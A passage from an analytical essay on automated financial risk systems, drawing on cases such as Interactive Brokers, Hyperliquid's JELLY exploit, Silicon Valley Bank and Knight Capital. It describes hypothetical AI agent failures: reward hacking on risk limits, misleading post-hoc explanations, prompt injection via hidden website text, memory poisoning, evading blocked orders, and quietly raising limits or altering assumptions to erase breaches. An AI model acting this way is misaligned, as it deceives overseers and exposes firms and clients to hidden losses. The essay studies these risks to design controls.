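The broker's liquidation engine didn't try to close these positions, even in accounts that were short of collateral. According to the CFTC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), the program that distributed market prices rejected negative prices as errors. The software that checked customers' accounts never received them, so it overstated what the accounts were worth. Customers couldn't see the negative prices on their screens either, and they couldn't enter sell orders once the price was below zero.

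A similar assumption about prices caused a second fault. For one of the contracts, the software required buyers to deposit $8,462.50 or the contract's full value, whichever was smaller. The full value is the most a buyer can lose only if prices can't go below zero. At $2.50 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels required a deposit of only $2,500, so the same money bought more than three times as many contracts as usual. Each of those contracts then lost $40,130 by settlement, 16 times the deposit.

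Prices were negative for only 22 minutes that afternoon, but the broker put its customers' losses at more than $82.57 million. It compensated 272 of them and paid a $1.75 million penalty. Working software would not have prevented all the losses, because it would have been selling into a collapsing market. But if the broker had sold a customer's contract at minus $10, that customer would have lost $27.63 a barrel less than one who held until settlement.

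A system that can sell without human approval still depends on people to keep it up to date. The exchange's owner had warned the broker about negative prices in notices published on 3, 8 and 15 April, and the broker had started testing the necessary changes.

These were all fixed rules, but an AI agent would have the same problem if it took its prices from the same feed. An agent that also read the exchange's notices might have questioned the missing prices, though the broker's staff knew about the notices too.

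Accepting every price leads to the opposite mistake. Compound, a crypto lending service run by software, once used a distorted price for DAI, a token meant to be worth $1. The price made borrowers' debts look larger than they were, and the software liquidated about $89 million of their collateral. Borrowers lost 23% of those assets because of the false price and another 5% because of the discount that Compound gives to buyers of liquidated collateral, according to *SoK* (2021), a survey of blockchain-based finance.

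A price filter strict enough to prevent Compound's error could reject a correct price and repeat the broker's error. Comparing prices from several exchanges helps when only one is wrong, as with the USDe token on Binance in October 2025. Software can also treat a rejected price as missing and alert someone, instead of continuing to value accounts as usual.

### Meeting a limit by selling the wrong asset

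A system with perfect data can still protect the wrong quantity. Suppose a fund holds 60 of an asset that is easy to sell and 40 of one that is hard to sell. The fund measures the risk of the first at 10% of its value and of the second at 20%, and simply adds them:

total risk = 60 × 10% + 40 × 20% = 14

The fund now has to reduce this to 11.2. Selling the easy asset costs 0.1% of the amount sold, and selling the hard one costs 5%. Removing one unit of risk therefore costs 0.01 with the easy asset and 0.25 with the hard one. Software that minimises cost sells 28 of the easy asset and none of the hard one.

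| What the fund sells | Easy asset left | Hard asset left | Cost of selling | Hard asset's share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the easy asset | 32 | 40 | 0.03 | 56% |
| A fifth of each | 48 | 32 | 0.41 | 40% |
| Only the hard asset | 60 | 26 | 0.70 | 30% |

All three choices meet the limit, but the cheapest leaves the fund holding mostly the asset it can't easily sell. That does little harm if the fund keeps the 28 it raised as cash. But funds that cut risk in a crisis often have to use that cash to repay lenders or investors.

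If the fund has to cut its risk by another fifth, the software sells 22.4 more of the easy asset, and the hard one makes up 81% of what remains. The easy asset runs out during the third such cut, and the fund has to start selling the hard one, probably for even less than it could have got at the beginning.

Selling the easy asset first is a reasonable bet that the trouble will be short, and human traders often make it. Software that minimises today's cost sells the easy asset first every time. A rule-based system can do this as easily as an AI agent, although anyone who reads the rule "sell whatever is cheapest to sell" can predict the result. The fund could add a second limit that caps the hard asset at 45% of its holdings. It would then sell about 17.5 of the easy asset and 5.2 of the hard one, at a cost of about 0.28. This is ten times the cost of the cheapest choice, so a safer target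 also makes every false alarm more expensive.

A firm that uses an AI agent may not know in advance which gap in its limits to close. The Financial Stability Board lists reward hacking among the reasons agents might make wrong decisions. It defines this as finding a shortcut or loophole that raises a system's score without achieving the intended goal. The fund's software did something similar, but its designers could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic. An agent that tries thousands of combinations of trades may find a loophole its designers never considered.

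Archegos's bets against whole share indexes show what such a loophole might look like. They improved its result in Credit Suisse's crash scenario but did little to protect the bank. An agent rewarded for improving that result could learn to place the same bets. Similarly, an agent that has to make as much profit as possible within a value-at-risk limit could sell insurance against a rare crash and collect the fees. If the recent prices used to estimate volatility included no crash, the value at risk would hardly change, however large the eventual payout.

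Human traders can exploit these gaps too. But the Financial Stability Board says that an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them, and that some errors may appear only in live use. Testing an agent before giving it authority to sell is therefore necessary, but it may not reveal every loophole.

### Profiting from a forced sale

A system can also have accurate data and a sensible target, and still lose money because other traders know what it will do. In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) analyse what happens when one large trader has to sell and others find out. In their model, the others sell too, then buy back at the lower price.

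In one of their examples, two traders each own 8 shares, and the price is 116. Every share sold lowers the price by 1, and every share bought raises it by 1. The first trader has to sell everything. If the second did nothing, the price would drop to 108 and the first trader would get 112 per share on average. Instead, the second trader also sells its 8 shares, at the same speed, and the price drops to 100. It sells at an average of 108 and buys the shares back at an average of 104, for a profit of 32. It then uses spare money to buy two more, which raises the price to 110.

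The first trader's 8 shares therefore have three different values:

| Situation | Average price | Value of 8 shares |
|---|---|---|
| At the market price before the sale | 116 | 928 |
| Selling alone | 112 | 896 |
| Selling while the other trader sells | 108 | 864 |

A risk system that estimated selling costs from ordinary days would predict a loss of 32, but the firm would lose 64. The extra 32 is the other trader's profit. This also weakens premise 2, because selling costs are highest when other traders know that the firm has to sell.

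The effect depends on who else is in the market. With many predators, each tries to buy back before the others, so the price falls less. If other large traders have plenty of spare money, they start buying at once, and the seller may even gain by announcing the sale in advance. The danger is greatest when a trader has a large position in a thinly traded asset and only a few well-informed rivals. Brunnermeier and Pedersen support the model with anecdotes, including reports that banks traded against Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, but they do not measure how common such trading is.

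Predators can also push a firm into trouble themselves. In another version of the model, a trader has to sell once its wealth falls below a certain level, and other traders' sales can drive its wealth below that level.

A simple drawdown rule makes deliberate triggering easy. Suppose a fund owns 100 units of an asset, and its software sells half of them if the price falls 10% from its peak of 100. The price is now 91, and each unit sold lowers it by 0.05, while each unit bought raises it by the same amount. A rival borrows 20 units and sells them at an average of 90.5, pushing the price to 90. The fund's software then sells 50 units, and the price falls to 87.5. The rival buys 20 units at an average of 88 to return what it borrowed, making 2.5 on each. If the fund hadn't sold, the rival would have bought the units back at an average of 90.5 and made nothing.

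Brunnermeier and Pedersen recommend keeping a risk strategy confidential and flexible. But a fixed rule is appealing largely because people can read, check and rely on it. A firm can show the rule to its supervisor and hide it from competitors, though they may still work it out from the firm's trades. The firm could also vary the trigger slightly at random. An AI agent is harder to predict than a fixed rule, so it may be less vulnerable to deliberate triggering. That advantage would shrink if a rival could experiment with the same foundation model.

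### The attack on Hyperliquid's backstop fund

On 26 March 2025, attackers used Hyperliquid's liquidation engine against the exchange's backstop fund. They chose JELLY, a coin that few people traded. Three linked accounts had deposited a total of $7.17 million, according to Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025). One account opened a short position of about $4.1 million, and the other two opened long positions of roughly the same size.

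As long as all the positions stayed open, gains on one side would cancel losses on the other. If the price quadrupled, for example, the longs would gain about $12 million and the short would lose about as much. But if the backstop fund took over the short early, the attackers would lose only the collateral behind it, and the fund would bear the remaining loss. So they needed the exchange to liquidate one of their own positions.

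Accounts differ on how the attackers triggered the liquidation. *Hyperliquid Attack by the Numbers* (2025), from a wiki sympathetic to the exchange, reports that they opened the positions at 12:53 UTC and asked to withdraw their spare collateral ten minutes later. The software liquidated the short within a minute. Arkham attributes the liquidation to the rising price. The withdrawal and the price rise probably both contributed, since the fund took over the short at about $0.0113 per coin, 19% above the attackers' opening price.

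Buying then pushed JELLY up to about $0.05. Hyperliquid's software combined prices from several exchanges, but some of the largest did not list JELLY, so a few smaller markets determined the combined price. A check for faulty data would not have helped, because the prices came from real trades. *SoK* distinguishes this kind of attack, in which a data feed correctly reports a manipulated price, from tampering with the feed itself.

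The fund's paper loss reached $13.5 million, according to CoinDesk's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025). Auto-deleveraging was supposed to limit such losses, but it never started. Hyperliquid later explained that the part of the fund that handled liquidations shared its collateral with the other parts. The software therefore treated the fund as having plenty of money, even though the position was losing heavily.

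People then overrode the software. At about 15:00, the validators, who run the computers that maintain Hyperliquid's blockchain, voted to remove JELLY from the exchange. By 15:16 the exchange had closed all JELLY positions at $0.0095, roughly the price at which the attackers had opened their short. That turned the fund's loss into a profit of about $700,000. The exchange promised to refund other traders with long positions as if it had closed them at $0.0376.

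The fund held about $290 million and was short about 398 million JELLY coins, so the coin's price would have had to reach roughly $0.74, almost 15 times its peak, to wipe out the fund. The wiki nevertheless presents the attack as a threat to the whole fund. Depositors might have withdrawn their money well before the price rose that far, and a loss of $13.5 million was serious in itself.

The override rescued the fund, but the validators who made it were not neutral. Blockworks' *A perp too far* points out that they chose the closing price as well as removing the coin, and that the exchange's own fund profited from their choice. The attackers had withdrawn $6.26 million and left about $900,000 behind, so their loss on Hyperliquid was small. They may also have made or lost money on other exchanges.

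The fund had lost about $4 million earlier that month, after a trader withdrew profits from a large position and the exchange liquidated what was left. Hyperliquid responded by requiring traders to leave more collateral when they withdrew money. According to the wiki, the JELLY attackers tested withdrawals and order types from 15 to 25 March, mostly with small trades. The tighter rule was in force when they attacked but didn't stop them.

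After the JELLY attack, the exchange limited how much of the fund could go into liquidations and set a loss at which auto-deleveraging would start, but similar attacks continued. In November 2025, someone built a position of almost $30 million in another coin, POPCAT, and let the exchange liquidate it. That cost the fund $4.9 million and the attacker $3 million, according to The Defiant's *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million Loss for Hyperliquid Vault*. ForkLog describes another attack on the fund, using the coin FARTCOIN, in which the attacker lost about $3 million on paper but had probably hedged on other exchanges.

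Hyperliquid's system was entirely rule-based, and its published rules and public trading records made it easier to study. An AI agent might have flagged three accounts with matching positions, but a fixed rule that looked for linked accounts could have done the same. A bank that set up a separate desk to take over positions from its software would need to limit the size of those positions, or traders could try to leave the desk with holdings they planned to trade against.

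### Faults that AI agents add

Agents can share all these weaknesses and have others of their own. The evidence for the weaknesses specific to agents is thinner and consists mostly of warnings and invented examples.

An agent might wrongly expect recent returns to continue. If a bond has fallen 1% a day for three days, the agent might predict another 3% fall and sell. That would be a mistake if a hurried seller had caused the fall and buyers were about to return, as probably happened to the quant funds in August 2007. Trend-following rules have the same weakness, but someone has written down how many days of returns they use. In an agent, the same habit could be hidden in a long analysis that also discusses interest rates and company earnings.

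A language model can give a convincing reason for a sale, but that reason is generated text and may not be what led to the sale. Suppose an agent sells a company's bonds and reports that the company's debts have grown too large, when the real cause might be the recent price trend. A reviewer who checked the debts and found them high would approve the decision and leave the fault in place. To test the explanation, the reviewer could run the agent again with lower debts and see whether it still sold.

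A rule-based system has less of this problem because its log can show exactly which condition caused the sale, though that condition may still be based on a false price. People also give misleading reasons for their decisions, but a firm that lets an agent act first and report afterwards depends heavily on the report being true.

False stories can also mislead agents that read the news. A rule that uses only prices doesn't use the story itself, but it may still sell if the story makes other people sell. An agent, unlike a price rule, may also follow instructions hidden in the text. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by specialists from European financial institutions, gives the example of a competitor that hides instructions on a public website so that an insurer's market-analysis agent reports false conclusions. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, misleading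 comments that included such an instruction greatly increased pricing errors. This kind of attack could be far cheaper than the one on Hyperliquid, which required millions of dollars in deposits.

The damage can also last longer than one bad decision. Many agents store information for later use, and the Financial Stability Board warns that attackers could insert false data there to influence an agent's behaviour over time. For example, if someone added a false record of missed payments by a borrower, the agent might treat every later delay as a sign of default and withdraw the borrower's credit, long after the source of the false record had disappeared. Rule-based systems can also use corrupted records, but tracing which record a rule used is usually easier.

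Finally, an agent may do something that nobody authorised. EFR describes a hypothetical wealth-management agent that meets its return goal by moving a client's money into volatile assets, even though the client has asked for less risk. A rule-based system can also exceed its mandate if a programmer makes a mistake or gives it access to the wrong accounts. But when a control blocks its order, a rule-based system does only what its programmers wrote for that case, while an agent may try another way to reach its goal.

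## Letting the system set its own risk appetite

When an agent tries to get around a blocked order, the bank can still see that something went wrong, because the limit people set has not changed. Premise 5 depends on a system's limits being sound even when the system changes them itself.

If a bond desk is over its limit and the software raises the limit, an auditor will find no breach, even though the desk holds the same bonds. Counting breaches is a fair way to judge a system that only enforces a limit, but it is almost worthless for one that can also change the limit, because that changes the standard the auditor uses. The auditor would need a standard the system can't change, such as the original limit or the losses that follow. But the original limit goes out of date, and the losses a board worries about most may come only once in a decade.

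A system that sets its own risk appetite can also increase its own authority. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a firm's risk appetite determines how much autonomy its agents may have and what they may do in each area. If a bank let software make any sale worth up to 5% of the bank's risk budget without approval, software that doubled the budget would also double the largest sale it could make without approval.

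### Appetite and capacity

The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) distinguish a firm's risk capacity from its risk appetite. Risk capacity is the most risk a firm can take with its current resources before it breaches a constraint, such as its capital requirements, its need for cash or its obligations to depositors. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk the firm is willing to take within that capacity to carry out its business plan. The firm's board develops the risk appetite with the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, and approves it. Those executives then turn it into limits. Supervisors should check that the board did not "rubber stamp" what management proposed.

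Suppose two banks could each lose $500 million before breaking their capital rules. One board accepts a loss of up to $100 million in a severe recession because its owners want steady dividends, while the other accepts up to $300 million because its owners want growth. Software can estimate the $500 million from the accounts, and people can check the estimate. No data can show which board chose correctly, because that depends on what each bank's owners and customers want. A system could learn from a board's past decisions to predict what it would choose, but only the board could confirm the prediction.

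The best argument for giving software some of this power is that capacity can fall quickly. If the second bank lost $250 million in a week, its capacity would drop to $250 million, below its appetite of $300 million, and the appetite would have to come down before the next quarterly board meeting. Software could make that cut by simple arithmetic, although somebody would still have to choose which businesses should shrink. Raising the appetite is rarely as urgent, because a bank that waits a few weeks to take more risk may miss some profit, but the delay is unlikely to make it fail.

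A system can affect how much risk a firm takes by resizing positions under a fixed limit, moving a limit within a band the board has approved, or changing the objective behind the limits.

### Resizing positions under a fixed limit

The simplest version works like a volatility target, dividing a fixed risk budget by measured volatility:

largest holding = risk budget / measured volatility

With a budget of 10 and volatility of 20%, the firm may hold 50. If volatility falls to 10%, the firm may hold 100. Nobody has changed the budget, but the firm now owns twice as much. When volatility returns to 20%, the firm has to sell half. If the price drops 20% before it can sell, it loses 20, instead of 10 on the original holding.

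The system also sells faster than it buys. Suppose it estimates volatility as the bond desk did, giving the latest price change a 6% weight. In the first ten trading days of calm, the permitted holding typically rises from 50 to about 62. After a long calm has raised it to 100, the first ten days of renewed turbulence cut it to about 65. The system sells about 35 in the time it took to buy about 12, because the same change in estimated variance has a larger effect on the holding when volatility is low.

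The economist Hyman Minsky argued decades ago that long stable periods make people more confident, so firms borrow more and the eventual crisis is worse. In the model by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand described earlier, the value-at-risk limit is enough to produce a similar build-up, even though the firms' attitude to risk never changes. Low volatility is not always misleading. Calm weeks usually follow calm weeks, so a larger holding is often reasonable. But the firm makes a mistake when it treats a quiet month as evidence about the next crisis.

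A second limit, on the size of the holding, would help. If the firm could never hold more than 70, it would have to sell 20 instead of 50 when volatility returned to 20%. But it would earn less during a long calm. This limit matters more when many firms use the same volatility target.

This kind of power is the easiest to accept, because a reviewer can check whether the system applied the formula correctly. But a board that approves a fixed risk budget should know that the exposure can still change.

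### Moving a limit within a band

Firms already move risk limits between businesses. The Financial Stability Board wants a firm to be able to raise one business's limit, with approval from senior managers or the board as appropriate, while the firm as a whole stays within its risk appetite. To stay within it, the firm could cut risk in another business, use part of a limit that another business doesn't need, or increase its capacity to take risk. Letting software make these changes within a band that the board approved in advance looks like a modest extension.

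Suppose the board allows the bond desk's limit to vary between $8 million and $12 million. On the morning when value at risk reaches $11.65 million, the system raises the limit to $12 million. It may have done so because buyers were scarce and waiting to sell would save money, or because the cost of selling lowers its score and raising the limit does not. The limit moves by the same amount in either case. If the score never penalises a higher limit, the system will raise the limit to $12 million whenever it would otherwise have to sell, so the real limit is $12 million. A board should not approve a band that reaches $12 million unless it would accept that limit every day.

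The desks' limits also can't add up to more than the total the board has approved. If that total is $100 million and ten desks have the same band, the system can't raise all ten limits to $12 million. A turbulent day would probably increase value at risk at most of the desks, so spare room would disappear just when several of them needed it.

A badly written band can let limits rise indefinitely. If the system may change a limit by up to 20% a month from its current level, it can raise a $10 million limit to $12 million, then to $14.4 million, and pass $20 million in the fourth month without breaking the rule. A band fixed in dollars prevents this. People can also let limits drift upward, as Credit Suisse did with Archegos.

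### Changing the objective

The third power is the hardest to control, because a small change in what the system measures can hide a large risk. Suppose a desk with a $5 million limit has sold insurance against a market crash. It loses nothing on 995 days out of 1,000 and $20 million on each of the other five.

If the system measures expected shortfall over the worst 1% of days, it averages the ten worst days and gets $10 million, twice the limit. If it switches to value at risk at the same 1% level, it gets zero, because the desk loses nothing on more than 99% of days. A board that set the limit to prevent large losses would hardly accept the change, but the system could truthfully report that risk was within the limit without having made any trades.

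An objective can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that controls on models assume a model stays the same between reviews. But an AI provider can update the language model behind a bank's agent without going through the bank's approval process. Suppose the agent is instructed to keep lending on commercial property "prudent". Before an update, it might allow such lending to reach 10% of all loans, and afterwards 15%. The bank's appetite for this lending would in practice have grown by half, even though the instruction was the same.

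*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes counting this changeability as a separate risk. It scores a system from 1 to 3 on its autonomy, how hard its actions are to undo, how much damage it could do and how quickly its policy can change. A weighted average of 2.5 or more would trigger mandatory controls. With equal weights, the paper's example, a trading agent that keeps learning while it trades, scores 2.5 to 2.75. If the agent stopped learning after its last review, it would score 2 to 2.25, below the threshold.

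But each firm would choose its own weights. If a firm gave changeability a weight of 10% and the other three 30% each, the agent's lower score would be 2.4. The firm could then avoid the controls without changing the agent, even though the score is meant to catch systems that alter their own standards.

Sometimes the objective is out of date. A war or a new law may make the board's plan unworkable, and software might detect this before the directors do. The system can propose a new objective without having the power to adopt it.

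### Cutting until the firm has no business left

A system that sets risk appetite could also make the firm too cautious. Suppose a bank lends $100 million and earns $3 million after paying for its funding. It loses $1 million to defaults and spends $1.5 million on staff and offices, which leaves a profit of $0.5 million. If the bank scores the system only on default losses, the system can halve those losses by halving the lending. The bank's income then falls to $1.5 million, which only covers staff and offices, so the remaining $0.5 million of defaults becomes its loss for the year. The system's score still improves, and it could get a perfect score by lending nothing.

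This drift could be hard to notice because a bank's accounts show defaults but not the good loans it never made. Each loss gives the system a reason to tighten its limits, while nothing gives it an equally clear reason to loosen them. The Financial Stability Board states that a risk appetite framework should assess opportunities for appropriate risk-taking as well as guard against excessive risk, but its principles include no method for detecting a firm that takes too little risk.

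The danger follows from the incentive, but no failure of this kind has been documented yet. Giving the system credit for income would remove its incentive to stop lending, but would also encourage it to sell crash insurance. The board could instead set a minimum amount of lending. That minimum would be part of the bank's risk appetite, so the system should not be able to change it either.

### Silicon Valley Bank

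People also change the standard when they fail to meet it. Silicon Valley Bank, a US bank that served technology companies and their investors, collapsed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure that April. According to the review's *Key Takeaways*, the bank changed its assumptions to reduce its measured risks instead of fully dealing with the risks.

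The bank's assets grew by 271% from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the whole industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Interest rates were exceptionally low, and technology companies were raising a lot of money and depositing it there. The bank put much of that money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

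The bank had a limit for this danger, which restricted how far its economic value of equity could fall if interest rates changed. Economic value of equity is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. The bank had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption about its deposits. Low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because it keeps paying little for money that would cost more elsewhere. The longer customers leave their money in the bank, the more this gain offsets the losses on bonds. Analysts express this effect as a duration. Something with a duration of four years changes in value by about 4% when rates move by one percentage point.

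An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. A bank has assets of 100 with a duration of four years, deposits of 90 and equity of 10. Its risk limit is a loss of 10% of its equity value if rates rise by one percentage point.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on assets | Gain on deposits | Fall in equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.0 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 3.5 years | 4.0 | 3.15 | 8.5% |
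| 1 year | 4.0 | 0.9 | 31% |

Adding half a year to the assumption brings the bank back within its limit, although it still owns the same bonds. If customers move their money sooner than assumed, as in the last row, the true risk is more than three times the limit.

Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls the change poorly supported, because the bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown recently and rising rates were making customers move money sooner. The change brought the bank back within the limit for a time, but the bank then breached it again. Meanwhile, the bank was removing the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, because they would have reduced its profits if rates fell.

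That October the bank also changed its liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August the test had shown a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. Two new assumptions reduced the cash the test required by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made these changes, and the managers were also taking real steps to raise cash. The bank's last annual report, published 14 days before the collapse, left out the economic value of equity without explanation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*.

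The board's own statement of risk appetite was also inadequate, which shows that limits can be unsound even when nobody changes them. For interest rate risk, it included only a short-term measure of income, tested against a gradual one-point fall in rates. The board's risk committee received reports of the other breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did.

On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. The changed assumptions made it easier for managers to put off dealing with the problem, though they did not cause the losses on the bank's bonds or make its customers leave. But those managers had tolerated breaches for years, so a limit that nobody could adjust might have achieved little unless it also forced someone to act.

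### Whether software would be worse

Software could make the same kind of change with much less chance of anyone noticing. Silicon Valley Bank discussed its new deposit assumption with supervisors in January 2022, three months before adopting it, and the supervisors recorded no concern. A system that re-estimated its assumptions every night could add the same half-year to the deposits' duration in 50 nights, in steps of 0.01 years that would each look like routine maintenance.

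A manager might also consider only a handful of assumptions, while an agent could try thousands and keep whichever one removed the breach. A system rewarded for profit and penalized for breaches has much the same incentive to do this as senior managers at Silicon Valley Bank, whose pay was tied to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

The Financial Stability Board's principles leave room for this. Their definition of a risk appetite framework excludes the models that measure risk, although the chief risk officer and internal auditors must check those models. A board could therefore keep control of the written risk appetite and every limit, yet lose control of the actual level of risk to whoever chooses the models' assumptions.

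Software could do better in other respects. Silicon Valley Bank did no back-testing, which means comparing a model's past forecasts with what happened. In late 2022 its model predicted that interest income would rise while it was falling. Software could back-test every night and record each change to the assumptions. A system that could not change the assumptions would also have kept reporting the breach, whatever managers wanted.

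No study has compared people and software in this role, so any verdict is tentative. Software could well be better than people if it controlled neither the limits nor the way the firm measures risk. It would probably be worse if it controlled both, since it could adjust them faster and in smaller steps than a committee could follow. A few good years would prove little, because a system that had taken too much risk would also show strong profits in calm years. Supervisors treated Silicon Valley Bank's strong profits as a reason to worry less about its weak controls.

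### From risk appetite to acceptable controls

Nagaraj and Lee propose a way for a firm to derive the controls on an AI agent from a risk appetite that people have set. The appetite is the harm from the agent that the firm would accept. The acceptable controls are then all the combinations that keep the harm within those bounds:

acceptable controls = { m : X(m) ∈ A }

Here m is a combination of controls, such as how many of an agent's actions staff review and how many the firm can reverse. X(m) is the harm that remains with those controls in place, and A is the risk appetite, written as the range of outcomes the firm accepts. A sets a ceiling on expected shortfall for each kind of harm and limits the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. The firm, not the agent, then picks the cheapest combination that keeps X(m) within A.

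Different people own these boundaries. The treasury sets the limit on financial losses, the head of information security the limit on data leaks, and the compliance department the limit on broken rules. Only a firm-wide risk committee can accept more of one harm in return for less of another. The limit on catastrophes belongs to the board, the firm's lawyers or its regulator, and nobody may trade it away. Actions beyond that limit are outside the risk appetite, and no gain makes them acceptable. A large penalty would not have the same effect, because a system that loses $10 million from its score for a forbidden action should still take the action whenever it expects to gain $11 million.

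Nagaraj and Lee tried the idea on simulated customer-service agents that could move money. They varied two controls, the level of human review and how much of the damage the firm could reverse, and about 53% of the combinations were acceptable. Below a certain level of human review, no combination was acceptable, however much of the damage the firm could reverse. As they strengthened the controls, value at risk fell below the firm's $2,500 ceiling, but expected shortfall never did, because each rare catastrophe cost about $80,000 that the firm could not recover.

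A small probability can also be misleading. At a million sessions a year, a limit of one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 irreversible catastrophes. For such harms, Nagaraj and Lee would make the action impossible instead of setting a tolerable rate.

The numbers are illustrative, and the proposal covers harm from an agent's mistakes or from attacks on it, such as wrong transfers, rather than losses on market positions. A bank could extend it to the bond desk by letting the system choose between selling and hedging, while staff set the ceiling on expected shortfall and the largest sale allowed in a day. But someone also has to estimate how much harm would remain under each choice. When Nagaraj and Lee assumed an attacker 1.5 times as strong, the share of combinations that were acceptable fell from 53% to 38%. A system that supplied its own estimates could therefore enlarge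 the set of acceptable choices without changing the written limits, just as Silicon Valley Bank got back within its limit by changing its assumptions about deposits.

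## Stopping the system and undoing what it did

Premise 6 is that people can stop a system's errors or repair them. A bank may be able to do one without the other.

Halting a system prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. A kill switch, which some regulators require trading firms to have, halts a system at once or restricts what it may do. Overriding means replacing the system's decision with a person's, for example by letting the bond desk keep its bonds even though it is over its limit. Reversing means undoing an action the system has already taken.

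Suppose a wrong price has inflated the bond desk's volatility estimate, and the software is selling $142 million of bonds in five equal lots. Someone halts it after two lots, so the other three aren't sold. To undo the $56.8 million in sales, the bank has to buy the bonds back. If each trade costs half a percent, selling and buying back costs $568,000, and a 1% rise in the price before the bank buys would double that.

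A bank usually can't cancel the sale, because the bonds now belong to someone else. Hyperliquid's validators could undo the backstop fund's loss on JELLY only because they controlled the market where it occurred.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that cost it more than $460 million. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

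The program was an order router, not a risk system. It split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges until it had traded the full amount. Its servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that used a count of completed trades to stop Power Peg, but did not retest the function.

In late July 2012 Knight set out to replace Power Peg with new software on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new software responded to the same signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

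At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Once the market opened, Power Peg started handling customer orders on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept sending new orders after it had completed the originals. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some of those stocks and about $3.15 billion of short positions in others.

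Senior staff saw a large position building in one account at the opening. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused further customer orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had not told the staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

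If the positions had grown at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. Knight would still have had to close them, probably at a loss, because disconnecting the router would not have reversed its trades.

Knight's failure supports automatic blocks more than it supports relying on people. A program that blocked new orders once the account passed $2 million would have acted long before anyone found the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router. In October 2011, a Knight desk had mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then tightened the controls on that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

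The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement action under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Why a risk system is harder to switch off

Disconnecting Knight's router would have stopped the damage from growing, because the router was adding positions nobody wanted. Switching off a risk system also stops it from closing positions, maintaining hedges and enforcing limits.

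Suppose a desk owns $100 million of corporate bonds with a duration of five years, so they lose about $5 million if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The desk has hedged this risk with government bond futures that would gain the same amount. A false price then causes the software to close the whole position. It closes the hedge first because futures are quick to trade, then starts selling the bonds in lots of $10 million.

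| Time | Event | Bonds held | Bonds covered by the hedge | Result if rates rise by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software has not yet acted | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| 10:01 | The software closes the hedge | $100 million | $0 | −$5 million |
| 10:40 | The software has sold four lots | $60 million | $0 | −$3 million |
| 10:41 | A risk manager presses the kill switch | $60 million | $0 | −$3 million |
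| 10:45 | A trader hedges the remaining bonds by hand | $60 million | $60 million | $0 |
| 10:46 | An order sent before the halt goes through | $50 million | $60 million | +$0.5 million |

The switch stops the mistaken sale, but it leaves the desk exposed to a $3 million loss that its hedge had covered at ten o'clock. Letting the software sell everything would have removed that exposure, but the desk would have needlessly sold another $60 million of bonds, at a cost of $300,000 if selling costs half a percent.

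To fix the problem, someone has to know that the hedge is gone and have both permission to trade futures and a way to reach the market without the software. In the example, this takes four minutes. The late order then makes the new hedge $10 million too large, so the desk would lose $0.5 million if rates fell by one point. The software that would normally catch the mismatch is switched off. If it also supervised nine other desks, nobody is enforcing their limits either.

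The switch would have worked better if it had also cancelled orders already sent to the market. Knight's position limits had a related flaw, since they did not count orders still waiting to trade. The bank could also design the software to close a tenth of the hedge each time it sells a tenth of the bonds. A halt after four lots would then leave $60 million of bonds with a matching hedge. However, the software would have to make more trades, and the desk would stay exposed for longer if the original reason for selling was sound.

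The bank could also switch the system off in stages. On the bond desk, the first stage could stop all sales while the system kept adjusting hedges and blocking trades that break limits. That would be safer than a complete shutdown if the fault affected only the decision to sell. But if the hedging software used the same false price, it would keep making mistakes, so the bank would still need a way to shut the system down completely and staff who could run the desk without it.

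### Forms of human oversight

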